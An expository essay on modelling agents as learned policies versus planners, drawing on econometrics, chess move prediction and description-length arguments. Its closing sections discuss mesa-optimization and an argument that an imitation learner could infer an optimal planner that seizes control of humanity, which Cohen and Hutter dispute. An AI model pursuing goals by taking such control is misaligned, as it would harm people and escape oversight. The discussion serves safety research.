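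The drawback of amortizing is that the answers depend on the examples. If builders open a gap in the wall beside C, the courier's route to D shrinks from six steps to two, and she goes east. The old table still gives north, but the path searcher will find the new route if it is given the new map. A learned function that takes the map as an input might also predict east, but only if it generalizes correctly from the maps it was trained on. Millidge makes the same comparison with chess. A search program needs the rules and a great deal of computation, whereas a program that relies entirely on amortization has to be trained on millions of games.

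Millidge expects amortized systems to stay close to their training data, and so to be less prone to surprising behavior. One commenter doubted this because developers use extra computing power to generate more experience, as well as to fit a fixed set of examples better. With enough experience, the data would contain the solutions a direct optimizer would find, including the unwanted ones. The objection is a good one when the system can practice in a simulator, but it matters less for a predictor that learns from a fixed record of what people did.

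A different objection is more important to the question of whether a predictor contains a search. "Amortized" describes how a function was produced, which doesn't settle what it does when it runs. Training might produce a function that searches internally, because searching is the best way to match the examples. Millidge raises this possibility in a postscript, and a commenter complained that it deserved more than a postscript.

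Millidge thought powerful internal searches would be hard to fit into the networks of the time, because a single pass through such a network has a fixed number of steps and no loops. A commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs. Others pointed out that a language model feeds each word it writes back into itself, so it isn't confined to one pass. A network with a fixed number of layers is a highly parallel program, so by a theorem of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, a single pass most likely can't solve every listed planning problem with uncertain outcomes. This limit applies whether or not the network searches, so it gives no reason to expect a network to solve such problems by some other means. Experiments are needed to find out what trained networks do in practice.

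### Why a small table cannot cover generalized chess

Even unlimited training probably can't make every planning problem solvable with little computation, and generalized chess shows why.

A table of perfect moves needs an entry for every position, and the number of positions grows exponentially with the number of squares. A more compact scheme would store a moderate amount of data for each board size and use it in a short calculation for each position. A trained network works this way, with its weights as the stored data and running the network as the calculation. P/poly is the class of problems for which both the data and the calculation can grow only polynomially with the size of the input, no matter how long the data takes to produce.

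If perfect chess were in P/poly, every problem in EXPTIME would be too. Karp and Lipton published a theorem in 1980, which they credited to Albert Meyer, showing that EXPTIME would then collapse to a much lower class. Each problem in that class is to decide whether there is some x such that a quickly checkable condition holds for every y.

In chess, the claim that White can force a win normally has the form "there is a move such that for every reply there is a move such that for every reply...", and so on to the end of the game. If a small circuit could correctly label every position with either the number of moves White needs to force a win or "no forced win", it would be enough to say that there is a circuit such that, for every position, its label is consistent with the labels of the positions one move later. That statement has only one "there is" and one "for every", however long the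 game.

The argument against small tables assumes that no such collapse happens, and most complexity theorists would be astonished by one. Removing that assumption requires proving that general circuits for these problems must be large, and such lower bounds are notoriously hard to prove. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), reported in early November that AI had produced new lower bounds for restricted kinds of circuits, but none for general circuits of the sort that would prove P ≠ NP.

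The limit applies to perfect play across boards of every size. On an ordinary 8 by 8 board, a network can play extremely well without searching if its training covers the positions that come up.

### Reading the solution off past choices

Economists met the same problem when they tried to estimate people's costs and preferences from long-term decisions. The classic case is John Rust's 1987 paper on replacing bus engines. Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Replacing an engine was expensive, but an old one cost more to run and might break down. This was a planning problem because the best choice in any month depended on what he would do in later months.

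Rust wanted to find the costs that best explained Zurcher's decisions. His method, the nested fixed point algorithm, has two loops. The outer loop proposes values for the costs. The inner loop solves Zurcher's planning problem for those values and works out how likely he would be to replace an engine at each mileage. The outer loop then compares these probabilities with the records and adjusts the values to improve the fit. If the outer loop tries 200 sets of costs, the inner loop solves 200 planning problems.

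V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way around this in 1993, which they applied to couples' decisions about contraception and having children. They noticed that the records already contain a good deal of the solution. The softmax rule shows how. Divide the probability of one action by the probability of another, and the sum in the denominator cancels. Taking logarithms leaves:

```
ln P(a | s) − ln P(a′ | s) = β · ( Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, a′) )
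```

Suppose a softmax courier with β = 1 passes through C on 1,000 trips to D, and an observer counts 787 steps north, 107 south and 106 west. The logarithm of 787/107 is about 2, so north is better than south by two steps. This is correct, since the northern route takes six steps and the southern route takes eight. The observer did this without a map and without planning a route, because the courier had already done the planning and the observer could infer the result from her choices.

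In models like Rust's, the values allow for random influences on future choices as well, but the same relation holds with β set to 1. Engine replacement makes it especially useful, because a new engine puts every bus back in the same condition. If V(x) is the value of having a bus at mileage x, and replacing the engine is worth the same at every mileage, then:

```
V(x) = constant − ln P(replace | x)
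```

If Zurcher replaced 1 percent of engines per month at one mileage and 10 percent at a higher one, the bus with the lower mileage would be worth ln 10, or about 2.3 units, more to him. A researcher can use such differences instead of the solution that Rust's inner loop computes, and estimate the costs from them. Someone who only wants to forecast Zurcher's next decision at a familiar mileage can use the replacement rate at that mileage, such as the 1 percent or 10 percent here, as the forecast.

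The method needs an agent whose choices vary, for instance because it makes mistakes. With β = 10, the courier at C would go north about 485 million times for every time she went south. An observer would almost certainly count zero trips south, and zero has no logarithm. The more reliable the agent, the less an observer can learn from its choices about the options it rejects. If its mistakes don't follow the rule the researcher assumed, such as softmax, the calculated values will be wrong.

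Past choices are also of limited use when the environment changes. If the price of a new engine doubled, Zurcher would probably keep old engines longer, but his records would contain no decisions made at that price. The researcher could still use the costs she had estimated, but she would have to solve his planning problem with the new price to predict his new behavior. Similarly, she could forecast chess moves in common openings by counting what players did in a database of grandmaster games. Later in the game, the players usually reach a position that is in no database, so she could not use this method.

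## Cheaper models of the same agent

Real agents make mistakes, and an accurate predictor has to forecast the mistakes too. A model that solves the agent's planning problem perfectly may use more computation than the agent did and still predict the wrong action.

Suppose the courier reaches C without a route in mind. She considers the cells she can reach in a few steps and heads for whichever is closest to D, counting rows and columns and ignoring walls. C is two columns from D. If she looks up to four steps ahead, she finds no closer cell, so she has no reason to prefer north to south. If she looks five steps ahead, she finds the cell next to D on the other side of the wall and goes north. A predictor that plans perfectly forecasts north in both cases. One that copies her short search needs less computation and correctly favors neither direction in the first case.

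### Planning a little at a time

Most of the computation in inverse planning goes into solving the whole planning problem for every goal the agent might have. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by modeling the agent as a bounded planner, which can do only a limited amount of search. Its algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), assumes that agents plan a short way ahead, act, and plan again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

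Each time the agent plans, it draws a random budget, which is the largest number of states it will examine before it settles for a partial plan. It searches with a noisy version of A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. A* adds the cost of reaching a state, c(s), to an estimate of the cost from there to the goal, h(s, g). The noisy version picks the next state to examine with probability

```
P(examine s next) ∝ exp( −( c(s) + h(s, g) ) / γ )
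```

When γ is small, the agent nearly always examines the most promising state next. A larger γ makes the search more erratic. The agent's mistakes therefore come from poor planning, whereas the softmax rule models them as random errors by an agent that knows the value of every option.

To infer the goal, SIPS runs many copies of this imaginary agent:

1. It draws a set of guesses, each consisting of a possible goal and an empty plan.
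2. For each guess, it runs the limited search and gets a partial plan for that goal.
3. When the real agent moves, it gives more weight to the guesses whose plans predicted the move.
4. It extends a plan only when the plan has run out or no longer fits the situation.
5. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it drops the poor ones and duplicates the good ones. It can also bring back a discarded goal, or redo a plan from around the point where it went wrong.

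The weighted plans also predict the next action, although the experiments measured how well SIPS identified goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with full inverse planning, which tries to compute the value of every state for every goal and then applies the softmax rule. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when the agent had taken three quarters of its actions, and the average computing time per action.

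| World | Goals | States | SIPS | Full planning | SIPS time | Full planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67% | 92% | 2.55 s | 0.16 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | about 10^5 | 74% | 33% | 0.86 s | 154 s |
| Block Words | 5 | about 10^5 | 91% | 56% | 4.15 s | 63.6 s |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | about 10^30 | 87% | 5% | 28 s | 1,069 s |

In the taxi world, a taxi carries a passenger across a small grid. With only 125 states, full planning took less computation than SIPS and was, by this stage, more accurate. In the gem and intrusion worlds, full planning did no better than guessing, because it reached its limit of 250,000 updates before the values settled.

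The large gaps in accuracy therefore come from an unfinished calculation. The researchers also ran a version of full planning that knew in advance which states the agent would visit. By the same stage, this version was more accurate than SIPS in all three larger worlds, scoring 100 percent against 87 percent in Intrusion Detection. No real predictor has that information, so SIPS's advantage is that it works with very little planning.

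SIPS also handles failed plans better. In the gem world, each key opens only one door, so an agent that uses a key too early can get stuck. Eight people watched ten journeys, most of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged which gem the agent wanted. Their judgments correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of the version of full planning that knew the states in advance. When an agent turned back for a second key, people's judgments about its goal changed, and so did those of SIPS. Full planning attributed more of the turning back to chance, because the softmax rule gives a fairly high probability to undoing a step by mistake.

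Many of the test journeys came from the kind of agent that SIPS assumes, which made the task easier. On journeys by five human players, SIPS still ranked the right goal first in 79 percent of cases in the gem world and 73 percent in Block Words.

SIPS searches for a plan for every guess, so it still uses an internal optimizer. But the searches are short and run only when a plan needs extending.

### Inferring how far an agent looks ahead

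SIPS needs to be told how much its agents tend to search. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, inferred this from behavior. They gave each agent, or group of similar agents, its own distribution over search budgets, and averaged the forecasts:

```
P(a | s) = sum over budgets b of P(b | agent) · P(a | s, goal, b)
```

Many search algorithms can stop at any point and return their best answer so far. With such an algorithm, a single search that examines 100 positions also produces the answers for all the smaller budgets along the way, so the sum takes about as much computation as the term with the largest budget.

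Jacob and colleagues object to the softmax rule because its probabilities depend only on how good each option is, and not on how hard that is to find out. Suppose the wall beside C were much longer in both directions, so that the best route took 20 steps starting north and 22 starting south or west. The softmax rule with β = 1 would still give north 79 percent, because north is still two steps shorter, but a courier who looks only five steps ahead would not know which way to go.

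They tested the method on five artificial agents in a maze, whose search depths ranged from 1 to 20 steps. The method predicted 44 percent of the agents' actions, compared with 20 percent for the softmax rule and 16 percent for a search with a fixed depth of 20. The agents behaved exactly as the method assumes, so the result mainly shows that the method can recover a search budget when an agent has one.

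The gain was smaller for human chess players. A network trained to imitate human players predicted 42.1 percent of their moves. Adding a search of 100 positions raised this to 43.6 percent, and inferring the budget raised it to 44.2 percent. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players and for games with more thinking time, which suggests they measure something real about how people play.

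Extra reasoning helped even less in a game where a speaker describes one of three colors and a listener has to pick it. A model that took the speaker's words literally identified the color 83.3 percent of the time. Inferring budgets for reasoning about the other player raised accuracy to 84.0 percent at best. The literal model already had access to all three colors, so more reasoning could add little.

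### Predicting chess moves without a search

The usual way to make a chess program play like a weak human is to limit how far ahead it searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether this also makes the program good at predicting weak humans' moves. They grouped games from Lichess, a free chess site, by the players' ratings, which measure strength. The average rating there was about 1,500, and one player in ten was rated above 2,000.

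Researchers limited Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, to search depths between 1 and 15. These versions predicted 33 to 41 percent of human moves, and all of them predicted strong players better than weak ones. The deepest searches gave the best predictions for players of almost every rating, even though they played far better than those players. Shallow searches make mistakes that are mostly different from the ones people make.

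The researchers then trained a family of neural networks, called Maia, to predict human moves directly. They trained one network for each of nine rating groups, using 12 million games per network. Each network takes in the current position and recent moves and predicts the next move in a single pass. No search program runs on top, although experiments on similar networks have looked for signs of look-ahead inside the pass.

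Each Maia network was most accurate on players rated close to those it trained on, and predicted about 51 to 53 percent of their moves. Leela, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, predicted 46 percent at best. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting serious blunders, which are particularly hard to predict with a model of good play. Adding a short search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

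A heuristic policy model, which is a case of amortized optimization, predicted these players more accurately than a planner did and used less compute.

### Adding search back for strong players

Maia imitates strong players less well. Jacob, Wu and colleagues found in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) that the network trained on players rated 1,900 to 1,999 plays worse than they do in all but the fastest games. In Go, networks trained on games by masters had also not got past the middle of the expert range. Copying a strong player's usual moves doesn't fully reproduce the player's calculation in difficult positions.

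They added a search that stays close to human play. It is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time and uses the results so far to decide where to look next. At each position it follows the move with the highest score:

```
score(a) = Q(a) + c · P_human(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))
```

Q(a) is the average result of the lines that have started with move a, N(a) is the number of those lines, and N is the total over all moves. P_human(a) is the probability that Maia gives the move. When c is large, the search mostly examines moves that people would play, while a smaller c gives more weight to Q(a). The final forecast for each move is the share of lines that started with it.

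With 50 lines per forecast and the best value of c, accuracy rose from 51.1 to 51.3 percent for players rated about 1,100, and from 53.2 to 54.3 percent for those rated about 1,900. With the smallest c tested, accuracy for the 1,100 group fell to 47.4 percent. So a search can reduce accuracy if it strays too far from what people would consider, which may be why it made Maia's predictions worse in the earlier experiment.

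The same method raised accuracy in predicting moves in professional Go games from 57.8 to 58.5 percent. In a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, a related search played much better than imitation but predicted human moves only as well. Search can therefore improve play a lot while adding little to predictions of how people play.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a system that also predicts how long a person would think about a position and searches longer when the person would think longer. It explores an average of 50 lines per move. In 7,483 online games, its strength differed from its opponents' by an average of only 49 rating points.

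Allie's search made little difference to prediction, however, and a better network soon overtook it. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, built Maia-3 around the layout of the board, with a separate representation for each square. They compared it with earlier systems on the same 884,049 positions from fast games:

| Predictor | Search on top of the network | Human moves predicted |
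|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | no | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | no | 52.0% |
| Allie | no | 55.7% |
| Allie | yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | no | 57.1% |

None of these figures could get close to 100 percent, because people with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. Search added 0.2 points to Allie's accuracy. Maia-3 scored another 1.2 points higher without search and with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters.

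Some of what these networks learn would be irrelevant to an ideal player. How the players reached a position hardly affects the best move, but it often affects the move a person chooses. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports that giving a network the last 20 moves raised its accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and that adding information about the clock raised it by another 2.4. The network predicted 55.2 percent of moves, but in slower games than those in the table, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A planner given only the position and the goal of winning can't use the move history or the clock.

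Search improves predictions most for the strongest players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) had Stockfish evaluate the 16 moves to which Maia-3 gave the highest probabilities, then trained a small network to adjust those probabilities using the evaluations. Even for players rated above 3,000, the 16 moves included the one played in 99.7 percent of cases. For these players, the adjustment raised the accuracy of move predictions in fast games from 60.1 to 66.1 percent.

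Carlson also measured the error in the probabilities, as the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the move played. The system reduced this error by 4 percent for players rated 2,800 to 2,900, by 12 percent for those rated 2,900 to 3,000, and by 22 percent for those rated above 3,000. Training on the same data without Stockfish's evaluations showed that the gains came from the search. The gains were largest in positions where the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical flaw that the player avoided.

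The gains below 2,800 were under 1 percent, but most of those positions had no Stockfish evaluations, so this is weak evidence about whether search would help there. The group above 3,000 is also small, with 105 players. Carlson removed known computer accounts, which had supplied at least three quarters of the raw data at that level. Any computer accounts that remained would make search look like a better model of people than it is.

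### Short programs for routine behavior

A policy can also be a short program. *ROTE*, the method in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, uses a language model to write programs that would explain what an agent has done so far. For example, in one program the agent might walk left until it hits a wall and then walk right.

The language model writes 30 candidate programs in Python. ROTE gives each one a starting weight based on how likely the language model was to write it, and raises or lowers that weight according to how well the program matches the observed actions. A small allowance for error keeps one unexpected action from ruling out a good program. ROTE replaces programs that fit very badly, runs the rest, and combines their predictions.

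The first tests used a 10 by 10 grid with walls and colored blocks. Ten hand-written agents patrolled the grid or moved blocks around, some using simple rules and others using A* search. People also acted out the same ten behaviors. Another test used a simulated home, where a robot controlled by a language model did chores such as tidying toys, and ROTE had to predict which of 19 tools the robot would use next.

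The table compares ROTE with a language model that predicts actions directly and with AutoToM, which uses a language model to propose goals and beliefs and then does inverse planning. It shows each method's best result across several language models and settings.

| Behavior to predict | ROTE | Direct prediction | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, over several steps | 52% | 34% | 20% |
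| People, over several steps | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Household robot, next tool | 54% | 33% | 5% |

ROTE also beat behavior cloning, which trains a network to copy actions. But its comparison with AutoToM is weak evidence against inverse planning. AutoToM predicted people's actions no better than random guessing, which would be right about 17 percent of the time because the grid had six possible actions. AutoToM also ran on small language models and scored zero with two of the three. The comparison did not include SIPS.

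ROTE takes longer to make a single prediction than behavior cloning or prompting a language model directly, because it first has to write and test its programs. Once the programs are written, each further prediction takes very little time, whereas the other methods based on language models generate new text at every step. Over many steps, ROTE's total computing time was orders of magnitude lower than theirs.

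Given 20 steps of a scripted agent's behavior, ROTE could also predict the same agent's behavior on a new map without changing its programs. It was less accurate than on the original map but still more accurate than the alternatives.

The researchers also asked 25 people to predict what a human player would do next. Overall, ROTE was about as accurate as these people, and it was better on some repetitive patterns, such as going up when possible and down otherwise. People were better at predicting a clockwise patrol and goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. They had seen three extra examples of the player's behavior, which may explain part of their advantage. But they could also have done better because they recognized the goal and worked out what the player still had to do.

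A short program can still run a search. Python can express a planner as easily as a patrol route, and the best explanation of an agent that uses A* might be a program that also uses A*. ROTE discourages this by favoring code that runs quickly and has few internal states. In the simulated home, where the robot had goals and couldn't see everything, forcing the programs into a strict set of states made the predictions worse. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* suggests that inverse planning may suit such cases better.

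### When a familiar goal meets a new obstacle

People who favor goal-based models can reply that a policy takes little compute to run only because someone has already done the work of training it. Maia needed 12 million games for each rating group. Otter trained on 117 million games for more than 30 days, though on a single modest graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues trained Allie on 91 million games and found that the supply of human games was limiting its accuracy. Doubling the size of the network helped only slightly.

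Getting enough data about one person can be harder still. Carlson reports that adapting Maia to an individual player took at least 5,000 of that player's games. A later method needed only about 20, because it started from models of similar players. By contrast, someone who knows the courier's map and destination can predict her first trip without having seen her before.

The goal-based model SIPS needs a description of the environment, a list of possible goals and a rough estimate of the distance to each. In chess, the goal-based searches that predicted people best also used networks trained on human games to suggest moves and evaluate positions, so they needed much the same data as a policy, plus the extra computation for the search.

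The stronger argument for goal-based models is that they can predict what an agent will do in new situations. Suppose a player in the gem world has always walked straight to the blue gem, and one day a locked door blocks the way. A policy trained on the earlier journeys only has examples of the player walking toward the gem. A planner with a model of how doors work can predict that the player will first go the other way to fetch a key.

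That forecast depends on what the player knows and how far ahead they plan. A player who hasn't noticed the door will walk up to it before turning back. One who plans only a few steps ahead may waste the key on a different door. A perfect planner would fail to predict either mistake, but a bounded planner could allow for the second if it had a good estimate of how far ahead the player plans.

ROTE's lower accuracy on new maps fits the argument that policies generalize poorly. But Maia-3 predicts human chess moves well even though most positions after the opening are new to it, which suggests that the problem isn't always serious. Zhang and colleagues also tested Allie on games made of random moves, which look nothing like human play. Its preferred move was legal 99.9 percent of the time, and 96.6 percent when the king was in check. Allie had learned rules that carry over to strange positions,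 although a legal move is much easier to predict than a human one.

None of these chess experiments changed how the pieces move or what counts as winning. Such a change would be more like the locked door, and it should give a planner the clearest advantage.

### Which model suits which agent

A trained policy is the best way to predict an ordinary chess player's next move in a fast game. There are plenty of examples to train it on, the player has only seconds to think, and search adds little or no accuracy. The best players can see tactical problems in those seconds that the policy misses, so combining the policy with search predicts their moves better.

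A short program is a good model of someone following a routine, especially when there are only a few observations to learn from. The longer the routine lasts, the more worthwhile the work of finding the program becomes, because the program can be used for more predictions. A bounded planner is more promising for someone pursuing a goal in an unfamiliar place, if the predictor knows the place and has some idea of the possible goals. Full planning is still best when the world is as small as the taxi grid.

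The choice also depends on how far ahead the forecast has to go. If a predictor gets 57 percent of a player's moves right, and its successes are independent, it will get five moves in a row right about 6 percent of the time. A forecast of where someone will end up can be much more reliable. If we know the courier's destination, we can predict where she will be in an hour, even if we are wrong about several of her turns.

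Taylor expected planning to become necessary as thinking time increases. The chess results partly support this, since inferred search budgets rise with thinking time, and Jacob, Wu and colleagues found signs that their search helps more in slower games. But even a slow chess game ends within hours, and every position has a short list of legal moves. The experiments don't cover her clearest example, someone working on a research problem for two weeks.

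## Which model has the shorter description

Several models can fit the same record of an agent's behavior, and one way to choose between them is to prefer the one with the shortest description. A model's description length is the number of bits it takes to write the model down as a program, regardless of how long the program takes to run. A simplicity prior gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n, so a model 10 bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

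A preference for short programs tends to favor models that contain a search, because instructions for finding good plans are often much shorter than a list of the plans.

### An upper bound on the length of a policy

Suppose an agent follows an optimal policy, which is a rule that gives a best action in every state. Anyone can write that policy as a program by joining a planner, a description of the environment and a description of the goal. If L stands for description length, then:

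```
L(optimal policy) ≤ L(planner) + L(environment) + L(goal) + c
```

The constant c pays for the instructions that join the pieces together. It stays the same whatever the environment and goal are.

The bound can be far below the length of a table of perfect moves. For example, a short program can contain the rules of chess and a minimax search. In practice, that program would never finish choosing a move, but its running time doesn't affect its description length.

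A similar bound covers agents that plan imperfectly. The planner then has to include the agent's limits, such as the β of the softmax rule or a maximum search depth, and each of these numbers adds only a few bits.

The bound limits how long the shortest program can be, but it doesn't show how that program works. A minimax program can play Nim, but the exclusive-or rule is probably shorter. The lengths also depend on the programming language. In a language with a built-in route finder, the courier's planner would be very short. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, the size of a translator between the two, but this can be thousands of bits, so small differences in length mean little.

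### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues apply this reasoning to trained models. They argue that training methods generally favor simpler models, while some tasks need a very complex policy. Training on those tasks is therefore more likely to produce a model that compresses the policy, for example by storing a search procedure that finds the policy's details instead of storing the details themselves. Chess, Go and shogi have huge numbers of positions, but one general strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works well across all of them. Search would not help a model learn random labels, because they have no structure to exploit.

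The main illustration is a model that receives a maze and has to output a path through it. If the maze is long and complicated, a general path-finding program can be shorter than a list of the turns. Training that strongly favors short programs might therefore produce a model that can solve any maze, even if it only saw one.

This example depends on the maze being an input. If the program had to store the walls, it would usually be longer than the list of turns, because a map describes every cell and the path visits only some of them.

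It is also unclear how well the argument applies to real neural networks. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model that learns a separate output for every input will never be an optimizer, and that the shortest program for a task is more likely to be one. They are less sure about realistic training methods, which fall in between. One difficulty is that a program can repeat a step with a loop, which takes very few bits, whereas a network with a fixed number of layers may need separate weights for each repetition, so a search that takes ten lines of code could take up a large part of the network.

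### Counting bits for the courier

Suppose the courier has a few regular destinations, and the predictor learns at the start of each trip which one she is heading for. Suppose also that the path searcher's planner takes 1,000 bits, including its rule for breaking ties. The other lengths follow from the grid:

- A destination is one of 400 cells, so naming it takes log2 400, or about 8.6 bits.
- A lookup table needs 2 bits per cell to name one of four steps, which makes 800 bits for each destination.
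- The grid has 760 borders between neighboring cells. A map of the walls needs one bit for each border, or 760 bits.

If the predictor receives the map as an input, the map adds nothing to the length of any model. If the model has to store the map, the search becomes 760 bits longer, but the table stays the same length because its answers already account for the walls.

| Regular destinations | Lookup table | Search, map supplied | Search, map stored |
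|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 bits | 1,009 bits | 1,769 bits |
| 2 | 1,600 bits | 1,017 bits | 1,777 bits |
| 3 | 2,400 bits | 1,026 bits | 1,786 bits |
| 400 | 320,000 bits | 4,458 bits | 5,218 bits |

The table is shorter if the courier only goes to one place. The search is shorter if there are at least two destinations, or at least three if it has to store the map. Each new destination adds 800 bits to the table and 8.6 bits to the search.

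Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in how training spends its effort. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options still under consideration. Training supplies P bits in total, and the model will face N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. If training spends f(x) bits on building a search that supplies x bits whenever it runs, each situation gets

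```
(P − f(x)) / N + x
```

Suppose a search takes 1,000 bits to build and provides 20 bits in each kind of situation. Training could instead have used those 1,000 bits to tune the policy directly, which would give each of N kinds of situation 1,000/N bits. The search therefore provides more bits per situation once there are more than 50 kinds. This toy model assumes that nothing learned for one situation helps with another.

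On an open grid, the compass rule, "move toward the destination", is shorter than either the search or the table. It only compares two distances, so suppose it takes 100 bits. The path searcher can hardly be shorter, because it contains the compass rule, which it uses to break ties.

Walls make the compass rule wrong in some cells, but a list of exceptions can correct it. Each exception specifies a cell and the right step, which takes about 10.6 bits. If there are 20 exceptions per destination, the corrected rule takes about 320 bits for one destination, still far less than the table or the search. It remains shorter than the search for up to four destinations, or seven if the search has to store the map. With more destinations it becomes longer than the search, because each destination generally needs its own exceptions.

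### Paying for wrong forecasts

A short model is of little use if it predicts badly. A two-part code takes this into account by adding the length of the model to the number of bits needed to record what the agent did, given the model's forecasts:

```
total = L(model) + sum over actions of −log2 P(action | model)
```

An action adds 0 bits to the total if the model assigned it a probability of 1, 1 bit if the probability was 1/2, and 3 bits if it was 1/8. The model with the smallest total is also the most probable under Bayes' rule, starting from the simplicity prior.

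A model that saves 0.1 bits per action saves 1,000 bits over 10,000 actions, which is enough to offset the extra length of the courier's planner. Suppose the courier goes to a single destination and the uncorrected compass rule is wrong about one step in a hundred. The predictor assigns 99 percent probability to the step the rule predicts and divides the rest equally among the other three. The errors then add about 0.097 bits per step on average. If the search never makes a mistake, the compass rule has the smaller total for about the first 9,300 steps, and the search does after that. If the search has to store the map, its total becomes smaller after about 17,000 steps.

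The better model depends on how much data there is. With little data, a simplicity prior can favor a crude rule over a correct planner.

### Chess programs of very different sizes

Chess programs show how large the difference in length can be. *4ku*, by kz04px, is a C++ chess program that fits into 4,096 bytes, about two pages of plain text. Its compact build takes 3,937 bytes, or about 31,500 bits, and like most chess programs it searches.

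This figure leaves out the compiler and decompression program that the compact build needs when it starts. But GediminasMasaitis's *4k.c* fits a chess program into the same limit without on-the-fly compilation or external libraries, so the small size doesn't depend on that omission.

These tiny programs play very well. In May 2026, CCRL (2026), which rates chess programs by playing them against one another, rated 4ku at 3059 in fast games. Stockfish topped the same list at 3792. Chessdom's *Tiniest of engines produce a 3000 ELO+ show at TCEC 4k* describes a tournament for programs of at most 4,096 bytes in which the top two entrants, one of them 4ku, were rated above 3000.

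Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known attempt to play strong chess without a search program in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had Stockfish estimate the value of every legal move in each position from 10 million human games, then trained networks on the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To choose a move, their system has the network rate each legal move and plays the highest-rated one. No search program explores the possible replies.

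Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess and 2299 against other programs there. At 16 bits per parameter, it would take up 540 megabytes, more than 130,000 times the size of 4ku. Their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, was rated 2054 against programs and would still be more than 4,000 times the size of 4ku.

Lichess and CCRL ratings are on different scales, so they don't show whether 4ku or the large network is stronger. Stockfish has been rated on both, which allows a rough comparison. 4ku is about 730 points below Stockfish on the CCRL list. The large network, when rated against programs, is about 640 points below an older version of Stockfish that had 1.5 seconds per position. The Stockfish versions, hardware and opponents differed, but 4ku and the large network seem to be in the same broad range of strength.

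Later networks don't even compare moves. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a network from the Leela project that can play at grandmaster level using only its policy, which assigns a probability to each move in a single pass. It won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. BT4 has 15 layers, each representing a square with 1,024 numbers. In a standard design of that size, the attention parts alone would have about 63 million parameters. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes another large network from the same project, trained for playing strength rather than to copy a search engine. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) still cited 2895 as the rating for chess without search.

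In chess, the known programs that search are far shorter than the known networks that play well without a search program. But nobody trained these networks to be as small as possible, so much smaller ones may exist. The known networks' size also doesn't show whether they search internally. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

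Playing chess well is also different from predicting human moves, and a two-part code can give a rough idea of how many bits better predictions save. In the Maia experiments, Stockfish predicted at most 41 percent of human moves and Maia about 52 percent. If each predictor gives its chosen move a probability equal to its accuracy and divides the rest equally among 29 other legal moves, recording a move takes on average about 3.8 bits with Stockfish and 3.3 bits with Maia.

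A network with 10 million parameters, at 16 bits each, takes 160 million bits to describe. If it saved half a bit per move compared with a short search, it would make up for its length after about 320 million moves. Ruoss and colleagues got about 530 million different positions from 10 million games, so the 12 million games behind each Maia network probably contain enough moves. With 5,000 games by one player, the network would save well under a million bits, so the short search would have the smaller total description length, even though it predicts worse.

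### Whether simplicity favors a planner that is too good

A simplicity prior might also favor a better planner than the one that produced the data. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, raised this as a concern about training AI systems to imitate people. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model with a simplicity prior should learn something close to that planning process, but probably not exactly the same one. For example, a person might plan only a limited number of steps ahead, while the model infers a planner with no such limit. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered, and noted that the mistakes might be fairly harmless or designers might be able to rule out planning-like models.

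Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, call this the "simplicity of optimality" argument and set it out in four steps:

1. Achieving some goal optimally is often a simpler idea than achieving it as a human would.
2. A system trained to imitate people will probably find that optimal pursuit of a goal is the simplest description of some of their actions.
3. In similar situations, it will then pursue that goal optimally instead of as a person would.
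4. The optimal way to achieve a goal typically involves taking control of humanity and using all available resources.

Cohen and Hutter reject steps 2 and 3. They argue that step 2 relies on two different ideas of competence. Careful, sensible human work may look nearly optimal, but nobody has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task. If optimal action means doing that, no human action is optimal, and a system clever enough to plan this way should be able to tell human behavior from optimal behavior.

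They object to step 3 on the grounds that a predictor has to model all of its data. Even if people acted optimally in a few situations, a model that used optimal planning for those and human planning for the rest would be awkward and complicated. The argument would be stronger if every action in the data were optimal, but people can't generally recognize optimal actions, so it is hard to see how anyone could assemble such a dataset. They also consider whether a system could shift from the right explanation to a similar wrong one. They reply that training selects explanations by how well they fit the data, so an advanced system will probably make any small change that improves the fit.

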